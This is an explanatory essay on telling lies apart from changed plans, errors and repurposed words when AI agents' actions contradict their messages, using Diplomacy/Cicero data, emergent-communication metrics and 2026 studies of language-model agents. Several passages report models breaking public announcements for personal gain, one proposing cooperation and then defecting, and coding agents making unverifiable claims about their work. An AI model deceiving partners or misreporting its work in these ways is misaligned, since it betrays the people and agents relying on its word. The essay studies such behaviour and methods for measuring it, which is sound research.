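When an agent's action doesn't match its message, its partner's response helps to show why, because a lie works only if the partner takes the words literally. Suppose two warehouse agents have to fetch a crate and a barrel, one each. The first writes "I'll take the crate" and takes the barrel. If the second reads the message literally, it goes for the barrel too, and nobody fetches the crate. If both use "crate" to mean barrel, the second goes for the crate, and they fetch both items.

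| Cause | What the partner does | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Goes for the barrel | Do the mismatches stop when misleading the partner no longer pays? |
| Changed plan | Goes for the barrel | Did the sender learn something new after writing the message? |
| Inability to act | Goes for the barrel | Did the sender try to take the crate and fail? |
| Parsing error | Acts on what the message really said | Do people read the message differently from the parser? |
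| Repurposed word | Goes for the crate | Does the mismatch recur whatever the rewards, and does the pair succeed? |

The sender's own view of a message is a less reliable guide than the partner's response. In the Diplomacy games, players marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral. Experts judged 1,611 of the messages and identified 16 as deceptive, but the senders had marked only 3 of those 16 as lies. The senders had also marked as lies 72 other messages that the experts did not identify as deceptive. Some of the broken promises were probably changes of plan. One player wrote "Yeah I am holding London", marked it as true, and then moved the army from London to Edinburgh.

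Recipients were no better at judging which messages were lies. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, although Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did.

Even the partner's response can mislead the tester. The second warehouse agent might go for the crate because it saw the first one walk towards the barrel, or because it had caught the first agent lying before. With only two items, a partner that assumes the opposite of whatever a habitual liar says can do as well as one that has learned a new meaning for the word. To rule this out, the tester can put "crate" in a message that gives the sender no reason to lie, such as a question about where the crate is. A partner that merely distrusts promises should still understand the question literally.

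### Messages that match actions but influence nobody

A sender's words can be closely related to its actions even if the listener ignores the words. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, call a relationship between an agent's messages and what it sees or does "positive signaling". They call it "positive listening" when a message changes another agent's behaviour.

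They trained pairs of small agents on games in which the payoffs changed every round. Both agents saw the payoffs, exchanged messages made of invented symbols, and then acted at the same time. The researchers measured the sender's side with speaker consistency,

SC = Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) log [*p*(*a*, *m*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*m*))],

where *m* is an agent's message, *a* is its own next action, and the sum runs over all combinations. The score is zero if the message reveals nothing about the action. With two equally common actions it can reach log 2, or about 0.69.

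| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Listener receives random messages instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

In the second row, the listener never saw the sender's real messages, so those messages could not have helped the agents. Speaker consistency was still about as high as in normal training.

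Messages were related to actions because each agent used one network for both. To choose good actions, the network had to learn an internal representation that separated situations by the action they called for. The message output used the same representation, so its symbols tended to differ between actions even when that output was untrained. With separate networks, the relationship almost disappeared. The listeners also had little reason to use the messages, because they could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoffs alone.

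The same could happen with language-model agents, because one network produces both their messages and their choices. A high rate of kept promises therefore doesn't show that a partner relied on them.

### Measuring the listener's side

The simplest listener-side measure, instantaneous coordination, uses the same formula but replaces the sender's action with the listener's. It can miss real communication because it averages over situations. Lowe and colleagues give the example of a sender that always announces its action truthfully while the payoffs change at random. The listener uses every message, but its best action after a given message changes with the payoffs. Over many rounds, the messages and the listener's actions look unrelated, and the score is zero.

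An alternative measure, the causal influence of communication, is how far the listener's action probabilities move when the tester changes only the message. In the games with two actions, this score was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of test rounds, so changing the message had almost no effect in those rounds. In the games with eight actions, the figure was 99.9%.

Neither speaker consistency nor causal influence depends on what the words literally mean. A sender that always does the opposite of what it announces can have the same speaker consistency as one that always does what it announces. The next table shows the same problem for listeners, using three possible partners in the warehouse. The influence scores assume that the two messages are equally common.

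| Partner | Goes for the crate after "I'll take the crate" | Goes for the crate after "I'll take the barrel" | Causal influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the words literally | 10% | 90% | 0.37 |
| Reads them in exchanged senses | 90% | 10% | 0.37 |
| Ignores the message | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The score shows whether the partner uses the message, and the direction of the change shows how the partner interprets it. A tester needs both, along with the sender's mismatch rate.

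Wongkamjan and colleagues also measured how often suggestions persuaded the listener. Players entered their planned orders before negotiating, and the researchers counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient adopted a suggested move that was not in the original plan. People persuaded other people with 21.1% of their suggestions, while Cicero persuaded people with 10.9% and other copies of itself with 7.0%. These figures are not strictly causal, because a player might have changed plans without the suggestion.

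A further experiment did change the messages. In 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and four could not. The messages were either Cicero's normal ones, only those about game actions, or random messages from old games. The amount of territory the three copies won did not differ significantly between these conditions. Sending only messages about actions brought 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than sending random ones, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia brought 2.8 more. If the copies had shared a private code that helped them much, random messages should have reduced their territory more.

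### Language models that announce their moves

Recent studies of language models mostly measure whether the sender does what it announced. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-round games. Each model's prompt included its own public announcement and those of the other players, and the model then made its real choice. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

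Models broke their word 72.9% of the time when they could benefit without harming the group, but only 38.4% of the time when the group would lose. A new word meaning should not depend on who benefits, so this pattern suggests that the models were responding to payoffs. The researchers had also assigned the announcements, so the models never chose the words.

Another model scored the reasoning behind 20,428 of these departures, rating most as showing little or no awareness of breaking a promise. However, the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model could have detected the conflict without mentioning it.

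In a second experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the same group let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of each game. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke 61.9% in another. Llama 4 Maverick's rate of broken announcements ranged from about 10% to 98.6%.

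One result looks very much like a case of a repurposed word. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Everyone earns 3 if all order cheap dishes and 2 if all order expensive ones, but each diner gains 3.8 by switching alone to the expensive dish. Groups of Llama agents announced "EXPENSIVE" but ordered cheap dishes, contradicting their announcements 98.4% of the time. They still earned an average of 2.99, close to the highest average possible.

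The other evidence favours a literal reading. The mismatch rate was already 96% in the first round, before the agents could have learned anything from each other. In nearly every case, the private plan had named the cheap dish. After each round, the agents rated their trust in one another from 1 (a certain liar) to 5 (someone who reliably follows through), and the Llama agents' ratings averaged 1.07. If they had understood "EXPENSIVE" to mean cheap, they should have rated each other as perfectly reliable. The rating prompt, however, listed announcements beside actions, which encouraged a literal comparison.

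Their orders can't settle the question, since the expensive dish gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the others do. Speaker consistency can't settle it either, because it would be close to zero when the agents almost always made the same announcement and the same choice. A better test would be to replace some announcements with "CHEAP" and check whether the other agents' predictions change.

GPT-5.2 had a similar mismatch rate in this game, 96.7%, for the opposite reason. Its agents announced cheap dishes, ordered expensive ones and earned exactly 2. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents, both models began the same way, but by the fourth round they were truthfully announcing "EXPENSIVE", so the mismatches disappeared even though the orders had not changed.

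Shi and colleagues also found that a lone Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. They conclude that Llama treats announcements as binding and the other models treat them as cheap talk. Their compliance scores, which measure how often one agent's action is consistent with another's announcement, do not clearly support this. When Llama announced first, its actions were consistent with Claude's announcements 55% of the time, while Claude's were consistent with Llama's 80% of the time. Claude could have scored highly without responding to Llama's announcements, for example by always ordering the expensive dish while Llama often announced it. Lowe and colleagues identified this weakness in measures that only record which messages and actions occur together.

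### Negotiation and teamwork

Rates of broken promises are hard to compare across studies because researchers define promises differently. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents decided how much to contribute to a shared fund. Qwen made 143 explicit promises, such as "I will contribute 15 tokens", and broke 13.3% of them (about 19), roughly ten times the rate of any other model. Grok instead sent 657 messages about going "all-in". A tester has to decide how much "all-in" commits the sender to contribute before counting mismatches.

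*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) uses language models to judge whether players kept their promises. One copy of GPT-4o identified promises made by the model playing France, and another checked them against the next set of orders. Over eight games per model, Kimi-K2 broke the largest share of its promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash the smallest. Promises of support or help with an attack were broken most often. The second copy also counted indirect violations and failures to act as broken promises, so the totals may include changed plans and orders that a player could no longer carry out, as well as betrayals.

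Agents also break commitments when they share a goal. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the success rate of one agent that did both jobs. The agents broke explicit promises, ignored agreements about where their code should connect, and made claims about their code that their partners couldn't check. Each agent's success depended on the combined program, so deception is a less likely explanation here than a changed plan, a forgotten agreement or an inability to keep the promise.

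When the agents could talk, their edits conflicted substantially less, but they didn't complete more tasks. A tester who measured only final success would have missed this effect and concluded that the listeners ignored the messages.

A few exchanges in *From Apology to Action* (2026) show how much the outcome of a proposal depends on the opponent. Two agents repeatedly chose between Option A (defect) and Option B (cooperate). In one trial, Claude proposed that both choose Option B and then defected while its opponent cooperated, as we would expect if the opponent had believed a false promise. In another, Mistral proposed cooperation and both agents defected. The opponent may have distrusted the proposal or ignored it.

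In a third trial, both agents chose Option A and Claude called the round cooperation, although the word didn't fit the action. This is the closest of these examples to a repurposed word, but a single use could easily be a mix-up between two arbitrary labels. To show that "cooperation" had acquired a new sense, a tester would need to find that Claude repeatedly used it for Option A, and that an opponent chose Option A when Claude proposed to cooperate but not when the tester removed the word.
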